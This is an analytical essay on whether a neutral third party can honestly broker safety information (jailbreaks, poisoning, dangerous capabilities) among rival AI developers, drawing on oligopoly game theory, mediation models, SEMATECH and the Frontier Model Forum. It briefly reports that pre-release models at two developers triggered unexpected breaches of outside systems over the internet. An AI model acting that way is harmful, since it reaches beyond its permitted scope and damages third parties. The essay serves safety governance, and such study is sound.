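# Whether a neutral intermediary can be an honest broker among competing AI developers

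## What an honest broker is, and what it means to favour no member

An honest broker is a third party that stands between rivals, applies its stated rules truthfully and does not use its position to help one rival against another. The rivals here are frontier AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a handful of other companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers, staff and investors, but they also face many of the same dangers, and each learns things about those dangers that the others would like to know. An intermediary is any third party that carries, filters or judges information passing between these companies, whether or not it does so honestly. A member is a company that has joined the intermediary and agreed to follow its rules.

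### Why rivals would tell one another anything

Some of the information concerns attacks on models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model drop its safeguards, and data poisoning means planting corrupt material where a developer will collect it for training. Other information concerns safety flaws, which are faults in a model's behaviour, whether or not they have hurt anyone yet. The most sensitive information concerns dangerous capabilities, which are abilities discovered in a new model that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

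A developer that finds a flaw in its model has often learned something about its rivals' models too, because some flaws affect many companies' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. They compared published reporting channels, so they might have missed private calls between security teams. Anyone who discovers a shared flaw has to notify each company separately. If they notify only one, and that company doesn't pass the report on, the other companies' users stay exposed.

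*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern from the developers' side, in which a failure that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens to them. According to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*, pre-release models at both OpenAI and Anthropic recently triggered unexpected breaches of sensitive outside systems over the internet. An early warning from whichever company noticed first might have led the other to check its own test set-up. Gekker and colleagues point out that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months because models change so fast, and a warning that takes three months to arrive may be useless.

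Competing developers sometimes test each other's models without an intermediary. Felstead (2025) recounts in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models in 2025. But they tested only models that were already public, which Felstead counts as a shortfall. Testing unreleased models would give the earliest warning, but those are the models a company least wants a rival to examine.

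The obvious worry is competitively sensitive information, meaning information that would change how a rival prices, plans, builds or releases its products. Felstead's examples include future prices, product strategy and projected release dates. Felstead adds that a competitor with access to an unreleased model could work out commercial facts that nobody had told it. The other worry is legal. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts what rivals may agree on and makes some exchanges between them suspect. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from this that frontier developers need a third party, public or private, to share technical safety work. That seems too strong, given that OpenAI and Anthropic managed without one. Felstead argues more cautiously that most safety collaboration would probably survive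 a legal challenge, but that uncertainty about how an enforcer would see it deters the companies. A company whose lawyers cannot say whether a phone call is lawful will tend not to make the call, so on either reading, much of the most useful information would go unshared without a third party.

### What an intermediary adds

Unlike a direct call between rivals, an intermediary can remove the sender's name from a report before anyone else reads it, merge five vague reports into one clear pattern, or hold back a paragraph that mentions a launch date. It also saves paperwork, since six developers need fifteen agreements to deal in pairs but only six to deal through a hub. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes such a hub under the US Department of Homeland Security, through which each developer would see attack patterns the others had observed.

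A hub that keeps records of everyone's unrepaired weaknesses in one place is an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues raise this risk about their own reporting software and respond by storing no reports centrally. The person reporting a flaw chooses who receives the report, and the software sends it to them.

Several kinds of body could do the job:

- An association of members, which the developers themselves run and pay for. The Frontier Model Forum, to which six large developers belong, already passes information between them.
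- A paid evaluator, which tests models for a fee and may have staff embedded with several rivals at once.
- A government agency. Britain has one that tests frontier models, and the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers help in setting common practice while disclaiming any wish to mandate it.
- A standards body, which writes requirements and may judge who meets them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, on the model of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported.
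- A computing protocol, meaning a cryptographic procedure that lets developers learn a joint result (which attacks two of them have both seen, say) while neither company reads the other's list.

### The information boundary

Whichever body acts as the broker needs an information boundary, a rule that sets what information may pass, to whom, and for what use.

A hypothetical case shows why all of those parts matter. A developer's security team finds a jailbreak while testing a model that the company plans to release in March. The team's report contains the prompt, the model's name, its test scores and the release date. Under a sensible boundary, the prompt goes to the other members' security staff, who may use it to repair their own safeguards, but the name, scores and date are not passed on. A rival's sales staff also may not tell customers that another company's model is vulnerable to the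 jailbreak, even though sharing the prompt was proper. A rule that covered only what information is shared would not prevent that misuse.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets this kind of boundary. It lists three categories of information that members may exchange and nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. Gekker and colleagues recommend similar limits for any future body, with an explicit list of what is out of scope, so that a security exchange doesn't slowly turn into a commercial one.

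Under the definition above, the boundary cannot keep out all competitively sensitive information. Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can give real help to somebody making a pathogen. If it warns its rivals, they learn that such help is within reach of the current generation of models, as the warning intends, but also that this company has a model that can provide it. Removing names gives limited protection when only a few companies could have built the model. An effective warning is also competitively sensitive almost by definition, because a rival that takes it seriously will build its next model differently or release it later. Whoever draws the boundary is therefore deciding how much commercial information to let through for how much safety, and members will disagree about the right balance.

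### Three kinds of neutrality

People who ask for a neutral intermediary may be asking for any of several things.

Neutrality of rules means that the same written rules apply to every member. Neutrality of interest means that the intermediary gains nothing from one member doing better than another. Neutrality of effect means that the members' relative competitive positions are the same after the exchange as before it.

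Neutral rules can easily have unequal effects. In the reporting format that Longpre and colleagues designed, every recipient gets the same machine-readable report, so the rules are neutral. But the designers warn that the format may give an advantage to larger organisations, which have the resources to connect it to their own systems, while smaller developers face a higher barrier. An intermediary that wanted the small developers to keep their place would have to treat them differently, perhaps by lending them an engineer, and would then be using unequal rules to achieve a neutral effect.

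Neutrality of interest, which means having no stake in any member's success, is also separate from treating members alike. An association could hold every member to the same rules while drawing most of its budget from one of them. A university laboratory with no stake in any developer's success might still have different terms with each, because each company's lawyers bargained separately. A stake in one member creates a temptation to favour it. A body with such a stake may still behave impeccably for years, but the other members cannot easily tell whether it is doing so.

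In his 1902 article *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel asked what changes when a third party joins two who are in conflict. One possibility is that the third party is impartial and passes on only the objective content of each side's claims. This resembles an information boundary, though Simmel was thinking of filtering out anger, and an AI intermediary would have to filter out commercial advantage. An impartial third party may be a mediator, who leaves the final decision to the two sides, or an arbitrator, who makes it for them and therefore needs more of their confidence. An AI intermediary that only forwards reports is close to a mediator, but it becomes an arbitrator if it rules on whether a report can be shared.

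Simmel also noticed that a third party can be impartial either by having no stake in the interests that divide the others or by sharing both sides' interests equally. Parties who can choose prefer someone with no stake, which is why Italian cities in the Middle Ages often brought in judges from other cities. The second kind of impartiality is weaker because nobody can demonstrate that the third party's interests are balanced, and both sides are apt to suspect they aren't. An association that rival developers jointly run is impartial in this weaker way. It can still be honest, but its members have to take the balance partly on trust.

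Simmel's *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices", is a third party who profits from the rivalry between two others. This takes little strength. When the rivals are nearly equal, a little support for one side can decide the outcome, which is how minor parties extract large concessions in parliaments. If the same holds for AI, an intermediary has the most to sell when its members are nearly level, since a report that reaches one of them a week early may then decide who launches first. In the harsher version, *divide et impera* (divide and rule), the third party stirs up the rivalry on purpose. An AI intermediary would hardly need to slander anyone to do this. If its income depends on developers not dealing with each other directly, it already has a reason to keep them slightly nervous of one another.

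Simmel reported a partial remedy proposed for the English trades of the day, which quarrelled constantly over which of them had the right to a given piece of work. Employers could hold wages down by threatening to give the job to another trade. The proposal was to fix a wage for each kind of work, whoever did it, so that employers could still choose whom to hire but could no longer play the trades off against each other on pay. Written rules limit a broker in a similar way. They reduce the favours it can hand out, but it still makes the decisions that no rule settles in advance, such as which report is urgent. Members should look for favouritism in those decisions.

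### Fifteen attacks and three developers

Neutrality of effect sounds like the most complete of the three, and a wary member would ask for it. It can also have serious drawbacks, as a small example shows.

Developers A, B and C know 10, 4 and 1 attacks respectively. The 15 attacks are all different, and each works on all three companies' models. A developer that knows an attack can defend against it. An intermediary offers to run an exchange, and it could adopt any of several rules.

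Under full pooling, every member shares all the attacks it knows, so each ends up knowing all 15. A gains 5 attacks, B gains 11 and C gains 14, which eliminates A's lead of 9 attacks over C.

A might call that unfair and propose that each member receive as many as it gives, which sounds like reciprocity. A gives 10 and is entitled to 10, but the others have only 5 to offer, so it ends up with 15. B gives 4, receives 4 and ends up with 8. C gives 1, receives 1 and ends up with 2. A's lead over C has grown from 9 to 13.

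To keep the gaps between developers unchanged, the intermediary has to give each one the same number of new attacks. It can give each at most 5, because A lacks only 5. A then has 15, B has 9 and C has 6.

| Rule | A knows | B knows | C knows | Total | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Full pooling | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Receive as many as you give | 15 | 8 | 2 | 25 | 13 |
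| Equal gains of 5 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 30 | 9 |

The total column adds up what the three developers know, and its maximum is 45. Equal gains, the only exchange in the table with a neutral effect, reaches 30. The missing 15 are attacks that the intermediary holds but does not pass on. Of these, 6 would work against B's customers and 9 against C's, so an attacker with the full list will target C.

The size of that loss depends on how unequal the members are at the start. The largest equal gain is the number of attacks the best-informed member still lacks, so each of the others stays as far behind it as before. The loss is the sum of those distances, here (10 − 4) + (10 − 1) = 15. If the three developers had started with 5 attacks each, all different, equal gains would have brought everyone to 15 and neutrality of effect would have caused no loss. Unequal members are also the most likely to argue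 about neutrality of effect.

All of these exchanges pass the test of neutral rules, because each can be stated in a single sentence that applies to everyone in the same words. Yet one closes A's lead, one widens it and one preserves it. An intermediary with no interest in who wins could adopt any of them in good conscience.

The example is simplified, since real attacks overlap and one serious attack may matter more than ten trivial ones. "The same position" is also ambiguous. Equal gains keep the *difference* between A and C at 9, but A goes from knowing ten times as many attacks as C to knowing two and a half times as many. Keeping the ratio of 10 to 4 to 1 with A at 15 would leave B with 6 and C with 1.5, for a total of 22.5, half of what pooling achieves. So even a broker that promises neutrality of effect still has to say how it measures members' positions.

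The larger simplification is to treat knowledge of attacks as equivalent to competitive position. If customers choose models by price and ability, and not by how well they resist attack, pooling shifts no business and the conflict mostly goes away. If A has spent heavily on finding attacks and sells its models as the safe choice, pooling gives C part of A's selling point for free. How much safety and neutrality of effect conflict depends on how much the developers compete on safety, which presumably varies by type of customer.

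With those caveats, a broker has to say which neutrality it promises before the members join. A member that heard "neutral" and assumed neutral effect will feel cheated by pooling, with some justification. For attacks that threaten the public, the broker should probably promise neutral rules and neutral interest, and openly admit that the exchange will help the laggards most. A may still question why it should hand over all ten.

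### Neutral compared with what?

Neutrality of effect compares the developers' positions before and after the exchange. Using their earlier positions as the baseline assumes that they would have exchanged nothing without the intermediary, but the joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic shows that this isn't always true. The alternative baseline is what the developers would have exchanged directly.

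The choice of comparison can change whether a rule appears to favour a member. Suppose that without an intermediary A would have bargained separately with B and C, one attack for one attack, while B and C did not deal with each other. A would have traded 4 for 4 with B and 1 for 1 with C, leaving A, B and C with 15, 8 and 2. The rule "receive as many as you give" produces the same totals, so it widens A's lead over C by 4 compared with no exchange but changes nothing compared with the direct bargains.

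Or suppose A and B would have swapped everything and left C out, ending at 14, 14 and 1. Then the equal-gains rule leaves A at 15 and B at 9. B would have been level with A and is now 6 behind, so it could reasonably say the intermediary had favoured A.

No general principle settles which baseline to use, and the sensible choice seems to depend on the information. Rivals can test released models for flaws themselves, so some direct exchange about those flaws is a realistic alternative to using a broker. Direct exchange about the capabilities of unreleased models is mostly unrealistic because of legal constraints and commercial caution, so no exchange is the fairer baseline there. A broker could set a baseline for each category of information inside its information boundary, which would be tedious but would at least mean that arguments about the baseline happen at the start.

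### Favouring the members against everyone else

An intermediary that favours no member over another can still favour all its members over an outsider. For example, developer D is not a member and knows 3 attacks of its own. When A, B and C pool their knowledge, each of them knows 15 attacks, and D goes from being 2 ahead of C to 12 behind.

There are decent reasons for keeping some companies out. Gekker and colleagues argue that a sharing body needs ways to prevent free-riding if it is to last, and suggest membership fees, expectations about contributions, or reporting requirements tied to the benefits of access. A small group is also easier to trust with a dangerous list. The Frontier Model Forum has so far confined its exchange to its six members and says it is working to bring in other frontier developers. But restricting membership to prevent free-riding can also shut out competitors,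 and outsiders can't easily tell which is the purpose. While D is kept out, its users are exposed to 15 attacks that three companies already know how to stop.

More intermediaries will not necessarily fix this. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group around the chip-maker Nvidia, plans its own exchange for security findings. If developers split into separate groups, each group may treat its own members fairly and still fail to pass warnings to the others. Government proposals also have to decide whom to include. *AI Integrity* objects that the sharing centre in the US government's AI Action Plan would serve the critical industries that use AI but leave out the companies that develop it.

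The developers' customers are also outsiders, and are easily forgotten because they have no attacks to contribute. Simmel thought the buying public under free competition was the most comprehensive example of the third who profits, since it can hold out for better quality and lower prices while sellers compete for its custom. He added that "a coalition among them would at once reverse the relationship". Pooling attacks makes the product safer and takes nothing from customers. Exchanging release dates, even with perfect fairness to A, B and C, would benefit all three developers but harm their customers.

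## When rivals will tell an intermediary the truth

The exchange between developers A, B and C worked because A knew ten attacks and shared all ten. A could instead have shared only six, or ten outdated ones, and the other members couldn't have known what was missing. Members also have to trust what the intermediary tells them, and it can have its own reasons to slant a message. Economists have studied the members' honesty since the early 1980s, and political scientists have studied the intermediary's, mostly in the context of war.

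### What firms gain by pooling what they know

Economists started from trade associations, which collect figures from competing firms and send back totals. They modeled an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, in which each firm has private, imperfect knowledge. In Gal-Or's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985), each firm had its own noisy signal of how strong demand would be. Each firm decided how much of its signal to reveal, then chose how much to produce. In the only equilibrium, no firm revealed anything.

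Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, found that whether a firm gains from sharing news of demand with its rival depends on how the two compete. If they set quantities (Cournot competition), a rival that hears of strong demand produces more, which lowers the price for both. If they set prices (Bertrand competition), the rival raises its price, and some of its customers move to the firm that shared the news. This holds for substitutes, which customers would use in place of each other. For complements, which customers use together, Vives found that the incentives are reversed.

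The answer flips again when the private knowledge concerns a firm's own costs, a case Carl Shapiro and Gal-Or each studied in 1986. A firm that competes on quantity benefits on average from promising to disclose its costs, whatever they turn out to be. When its costs are low, the rival expects tough competition and produces less, which raises the price when the firm is selling a lot. When its costs are high, the rival produces more, but the firm is selling little and so loses little. Under price competition, the promise hurts the firm because the rival cuts its price when the firm has the most to sell.

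| Private knowledge about | Firms set quantities | Firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand they all face | Conceal | Share |
| Each firm's own costs | Share | Conceal |

The table is for substitutes, and for firms that decide whether to share before they know what they will have to report.

Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, revisited the top left cell with two changes. Costs rose with the square of output, multiplied by a number *d*, which made misjudging output more expensive and good information more valuable. The association also sent its total only to firms that had contributed. Suppose the price falls by 1 for each unit sold and a firm should give its own signal half the weight in its forecast. By Kirby's formula, two firms both gain from pooling if *d* exceeds about 0.37, and six firms all gain if it exceeds 1.79.

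Restricting the results to contributors greatly changes firms' incentive to share. In Vives's version, each firm received the pooled figure whether or not it contributed, so each preferred to stay silent even when both would have gained from pooling. Under Kirby's rule, only contributors receive the results, so whenever pooling is better for the firms than silence, no firm gains by dropping out alone. Real associations seem to have been less strict. Of the 64 that Kirby surveyed, 24 ran an information exchange, and only 8 of those restricted the results to contributors.

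Raith (1996) built a general model that has virtually all of these as special cases. In their survey chapter, Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, reduce Raith's account to two effects. Teaching a rival about the firm's own business always helps the firm. Teaching a rival about the rival's business helps if the firms set prices and hurts if they set quantities. News of shared demand teaches the rival about both businesses at once, so for quantity-setters the effects conflict. News of a firm's own costs, if they are unrelated to the rival's, has only the helpful effect. (The bottom right cell of the table falls outside their formula, which has no term in which a firm's unknown cost multiplies its rival's price.)

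Currarini and Feri also find that a whole industry gains from pooling its knowledge of demand if *s* is below 2/(*n* + 1). Here *n* is the number of firms, and *s* measures how closely their products substitute for one another, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. This limit is 0.67 for two firms and 0.29 for six, so a larger group of close rivals has a harder time agreeing.

Smaller clubs may still form. Currarini and Feri found that pairs of firms can gain from sharing even when all the products are identical, provided the errors in the firms' signals are correlated. Two firms that share their signals learn something about what the outsiders believe, while the outsiders learn nothing. The gain grows with the number of outsiders. This is a reason to take seriously the case in which A and B share everything with each other and nothing with C.

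It isn't obvious whether AI developers belong in the table's column for firms that set prices or the one for firms that set quantities. They post prices for access to their models, but they also have to arrange computing capacity well in advance, and Kirby points to a result that firms which choose capacity first and prices later can reach the same outcome as firms that set quantities. The useful part of this literature for a broker is probably Raith's approach, which is to ask what a rival will do differently once it has the information and whether the sender wants that change.

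### Why firms misreport

All of these models assume that a firm which shares tells the truth. Kirby states this assumption and defends it partly by arguing that one firm can't distort a total much. In 1993 the accounting scholar Amir Ziv dropped it and found that firms able to mislead one another always would. Ziv's firms set quantities and know their own costs, so according to the table they should share. But each firm wants its rivals to think its costs are low, because they would then produce less. The rivals can't easily check, because the true figures are in internal accounts that no outsider audits.

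Ziv's remedy, described in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), was to charge each firm a fee that rises as its reported cost falls, which discourages firms from understating their costs. The fees can go to the other members, which reduces the waste, but they sometimes still cost the firms more than the information is worth.

An intermediary can sometimes do better without fees. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) gives an example in which two firms sell the same product and the price is 3 minus their total output. Each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 2, and only that firm knows which. Suppose neither can make more than 0.9 units and each has a 70% chance of having the lower cost.

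If the firms announce their costs to each other, a high-cost firm that tells the truth expects a profit of 0.035. If it instead claims to be low-cost and is believed, a high-cost rival will cut its output from 0.33 to 0.05, and the liar's expected profit will roughly double, to 0.069. Both firms can work this out, so neither believes the other.

Each firm can instead report privately to an intermediary, which announces "both high" if both report high costs and otherwise stays silent. A high-cost firm can still get a high-cost rival to cut output by claiming low costs. But the intermediary then always stays silent, so the lying firm has to choose its own output without knowing whether its rival's costs are high or low. The expected profit from lying falls to 0.032, slightly less than the 0.035 from telling the truth, so both firms report honestly.

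The intermediary gets the truth here by withholding information from firms that lie. The margin is thin, and with these numbers the scheme fails if the chance of a low-cost rival drops below about 63%. It also needs members who want to know something about each other, because a member with nothing to learn loses nothing by lying.

### A small model of security findings

A security finding, such as a new jailbreak, is neither a demand forecast nor a cost figure, but a company deciding whether to share one faces a similar trade-off. Suppose a rival's finding is worth *v* to a member, and that contributing a finding of its own costs the member *c* in engineers' and lawyers' time. Suppose also that each unit of the rival's gain costs the member a fraction *L*, because the rival is now a stronger competitor. With two members, findings of equal value and a rule that only contributors receive, a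 contributor gains *v*, pays *c* and loses *Lv*. Contributing therefore pays if

*v*(1 − *L*) ≥ *c*.

Let *v* be 10 and *c* be 2. If *L* is 0.3, the member gains 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 by sharing its finding. If *L* is 0.9, sharing would yield 10 − 9 − 2 = −1, so the member keeps the finding to itself. The member breaks even at *L* = 0.8.

Members that know different numbers of attacks will join at different levels of rivalry. In the earlier example, A, B and C know 10, 4 and 1 attacks. Suppose each attack is worth 1 and taking part reduces each member's gain by 1. If A joins the pool, it receives 5 attacks and gives 10 to each of two rivals, so it gains 5 − 1 − 20*L* and benefits only if *L* is below 0.2. C receives 14 attacks and gives 1 to each rival, so it gains 14 − 1 − 2*L* and would join under practically any degree of rivalry. The developer with the most to tell is therefore the hardest to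 recruit. A contributors-only rule doesn't change that, because A is deterred by the help it gives the others.

Nobody seems to have measured how large *L* is for AI developers. Gordon and colleagues left the effect out of their model of security sharing to study subtler obstacles, but they noted that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has, for that reason alone, some incentive not to share.

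Fiercer competition may not raise *L*. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing makes customers more confident in both products, which raises demand for both, and it also softens price competition. The more easily customers can swap one product for the other, the more valuable sharing becomes. This result depends heavily on the assumption that one firm's openness raises demand for the whole industry, which is plausible when customers fear the technology in general but less so when they are choosing the safest supplier. If a disaster at one AI company would bring angry customers and new laws down on all of them, *L* could even be negative, and a member would gain from protecting its rivals.

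The model also doesn't account for honesty. Suppose a member can send in a worthless finding at a cost of 0.2. Its rival gains nothing, so the member loses nothing to competition, and it still receives a finding worth 10. Its profit is 9.8, against 5 for contributing honestly. A rule that only contributors receive findings therefore gets members to contribute something, but not necessarily anything useful.

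A broker for AI security is better placed here than Ziv's trade association. A recipient can run a reported jailbreak against its own model and see within minutes whether it works, whereas no rival can check a firm's reported costs this way. So an intermediary can reject stale and invented reports, or count only the ones that worked. It cannot test a company's claim to have found nothing else, so a company can still lie by omission. A cryptographic protocol doesn't prevent this, since it computes on whatever list each company submits.

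### When everyone receives regardless

Many exchanges send their warnings to every member, including those that have not contributed. This removes the reason to contribute, though it seems decent when the warning is about public danger. With *v* = 10, *c* = 2 and *L* = 0.3, one member's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival contributes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives: contribute | 5 | −5 |
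| Everyone receives: withhold | 10 | 0 |
| Only contributors receive: contribute | 5 | −2 |
| Only contributors receive: withhold | 0 | 0 |

If everyone receives the shared information, each member does better by withholding, whatever its rival does. Both therefore withhold and get 0, though each would have got 5 if both had contributed. If only contributors receive it, a member does best by copying its rival. Mutual contribution is then stable, but so is mutual withholding, so someone has to start the exchange. Gal-Or and Ghose similarly found that more sharing by one firm leads the other to share more. They also found that firms share more when they join one after another, because the first to join commits itself and the next responds.

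Gordon and colleagues studied how sharing also affects the effort members put into finding weaknesses. In their model, part of each firm's security spending benefits its partner, and each firm responds by spending less. Both can still reach the same level of security for less money, but whether they end up safer or less safe depends on how well the partner's spending substitutes for their own. If each firm decides for itself, it will try to rely on the other's work and break its agreement to share, and the two will invest too little. Gordon and colleagues concluded that members need some added incentive to share, and criticised the US government for promoting sharing organisations without providing one.

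Since 1998 the US government has encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Nineteen technology companies announced one for their own industry in January 2001. The centres rarely publish what each member contributes, so there is mostly indirect evidence on free riding, where members use others' information without sharing their own. In 2009 the payment processor Heartland disclosed an enormous theft of card data, after making mistakes much like those that had already exposed other companies, including the retailer TJX. The financial industry had had a centre for years, but Heartland evidently hadn't received the lesson in a form it could use. The case is consistent with free riding, but also with Heartland failing to read what it was sent.

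Companies may also keep quiet because they fear leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 the security firm NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet vulnerabilities, of passing NGSS's reports to third parties that included potential competitors. NGSS cut its ties with CERT. In another case a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. A leak makes contributing riskier for every member, including those whose reports stayed safe, and a contributors-only rule doesn't reduce that risk.

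### What the chip-makers held back

SEMATECH is a larger test of what rivals will share. Fourteen American chip-makers, alarmed by Japanese competition, founded the research consortium in 1987, and the US government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. The members originally planned to develop better manufacturing processes together. But each company's manufacturing process was a large part of its advantage over the others, so the companies were unwilling to bring their best process knowledge into a shared laboratory.

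SEMATECH then shifted much of its effort to the suppliers of chip-making equipment. In the small model's terms, process knowledge had a high *L*, because one member's gain came largely at another's expense. Better equipment helped all the members against foreign producers, and none of them had to reveal how it ran its factory. But companies outside the consortium could buy the improved machines too, which was another kind of free riding.

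The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH membership led companies to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as a sign that members were sharing results instead of each paying for the same research. That reading is reasonable, and SEMATECH evidently did share something. But Gordon and colleagues' model also produces lower spending, whether or not sharing makes everyone safer, so the estimate can't settle whether members were pooling their work or relying on others to do it. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that did may have cut spending anyway.

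A similar fall in spending would be more worrying among AI developers. Two teams that search the same kind of model for dangerous behaviour partly duplicate each other's work, but one may catch what the other missed, whereas two laboratories that develop the same etching process have wasted money.

### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Even if the members report honestly, they still have to decide whether to believe the intermediary, and the usual advice is to choose one with no favourites. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, wrote that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral". Haig's envoy correctly told the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

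*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argued that neutrality wouldn't have helped. The paper considers a mediator who advises one side, here called the holder, about whether the other side, the challenger, is willing to fight.

1. The holder doesn't know how costly the challenger would find a fight. The mediator has some independent evidence, which is right more often than not.
2. The mediator's words are cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing and matter only if the holder believes them.
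3. A holder who believes that the challenger will fight makes a bigger concession.
4. A bigger concession makes a fight less likely, whatever the challenger is really like.
5. The mediator wants to avoid a fight and doesn't care about the terms of the deal.
6. So the mediator will say "they will fight" whatever the evidence shows. The holder knows this, and the statement carries no information.

If a mediator's evidence suggests that the challenger will back down and the mediator says so, the chance of conflict is 20% with the numbers Kydd uses for illustration. Falsely warning that the challenger will fight cuts it to about 3%. Only a mediator who also wants the holder to keep as much as possible would accept the extra risk of telling the truth, so the holder can believe that mediator's warnings. Kydd's example is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in 1999. Russia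 was known to sympathise with Serbia, so Slobodan Milosevic had reason to listen when Russians said that NATO was preparing to invade.

How much a mediator must favor the holder depends heavily on how reliable the mediator's evidence is. In Kydd's illustration the evidence is wrong 40% of the time, and the mediator has to care about the holder's share at least 78% as much as the holder does. If the evidence is wrong only 10% of the time, under Kydd's formulas the requirement falls to 17%, and with perfect evidence it disappears, because a mediator who knows that the challenger will back down can say so without risking a fight. The case against neutral mediators therefore applies mostly to those who are unsure what the challenger will do.

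An AI intermediary that cares only about safety is in much the same position as the peacemaker. Suppose it has weak evidence that a new attack is serious. A false alarm does it little harm and makes members more careful, so it will be tempted to call every attack urgent, and members will learn to discount its warnings. A developer might give more weight to a call for delay from a body that plainly wants it to succeed commercially, but that sympathy would make the body suspect to that developer's rivals. Kydd's solution works for one listener at a time, and a broker with six competing members can't favor them all.

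### A standing body with a reputation to lose

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, disputed the conclusion with a similar model and with data on international disputes, and found that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Part of the disagreement is about what "impartial" means. Kydd's unbiased mediator has no view about the terms of a deal, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator may prefer an outcome between the settlements that the two sides would each like. That preference gives it some reason not to seek peace on just any terms.

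Kydd reached a partly similar view in a later model of how two parties build trust, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006). In it, a mediator who meets the parties only once is credible if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position and isn't too averse to conflict. A mediator who wants only cooperation still fails, as does one who favours a side. But wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues tested related ideas on disputes from 1816 to 2001. They found support for Kydd's point about bias, but also ways for unbiased mediators to become credible. Democracies, for instance, mediated more often and more successfully, perhaps because a democratic government suffers more if it is caught deceiving.

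Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, found that in the bargaining they studied, a mediator who knows only what the parties have told it cannot improve the outcome, whatever its preferences and however many times it goes back and forth. If a party expects the mediator to pass on its statement and the other side to believe it, the party has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to its opponent. To help, the mediator needs an independent source of information.

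This looks inconsistent with Goltsman and Pavlov, whose intermediary knew only what the firms reported. The difference seems to be that a high-cost firm that lied lost the chance to learn about its rival, and it needed that knowledge to choose its output. In Fey and Ramsay's simplest case, the party with the secret only wants a better offer and doesn't need to learn anything, so the mediator can't punish a lie by withholding information. AI developers exchanging information about attacks are closer to the two firms, since each wants to know what the others know. If the intermediary is asking developers whether they would really delay a release, they are closer to Fey and Ramsay's bargainers, and it should expect them to bluff.

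Several of Kydd's assumptions from 2003 fit a standing body badly. Haig had one crisis to settle, while a body like the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have signed a sharing agreement, would pass on warnings for years. Suppose that an intermediary gains *g* from a false statement, that members discover the falsehood with probability *q*, and that the intermediary then loses trust and membership worth *R*. It will stay honest if *qR* is at least *g*. If *g* is 3 and *q* is 0.2, *R* must be at least 15. If members discover nine lies in ten, an *R* of 3.4 is enough.

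The probability of discovery depends heavily on what the intermediary says. If it tells A that a certain prompt defeats A's safeguards, A can try the prompt the same day. If it tells A that another member will postpone a release provided A does the same, A may not find out for months whether this was true, and even then will find it hard to tell whether the member broke its promise or the intermediary invented it. A developer that heeds a warning of danger and fixes its model may never learn whether the danger was real. Reputation therefore does most to keep an intermediary honest about technical findings, which members could mostly have checked anyway, and least about rivals' intentions. Warnings fall in between, and attaching the evidence to each one, as far as is safe, would raise *q* for them.

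## How the Frontier Model Forum passes information between its members

The Frontier Model Forum runs the only working exchange through which several leading AI developers tell each other about attacks and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Much of the information they share seems to be technical findings that recipients can check themselves, so members have less to fear from a dishonest intermediary. The Forum has published an outline of the exchange's rules but very little about how it works in practice.

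### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what the members could safely exchange. All six members then signed an agreement, which the Forum made public in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director described it to Congress as a voluntary "side agreement". Joining the Forum and signing the agreement are therefore separate steps, and a member that signs apparently doesn't have to share any information.

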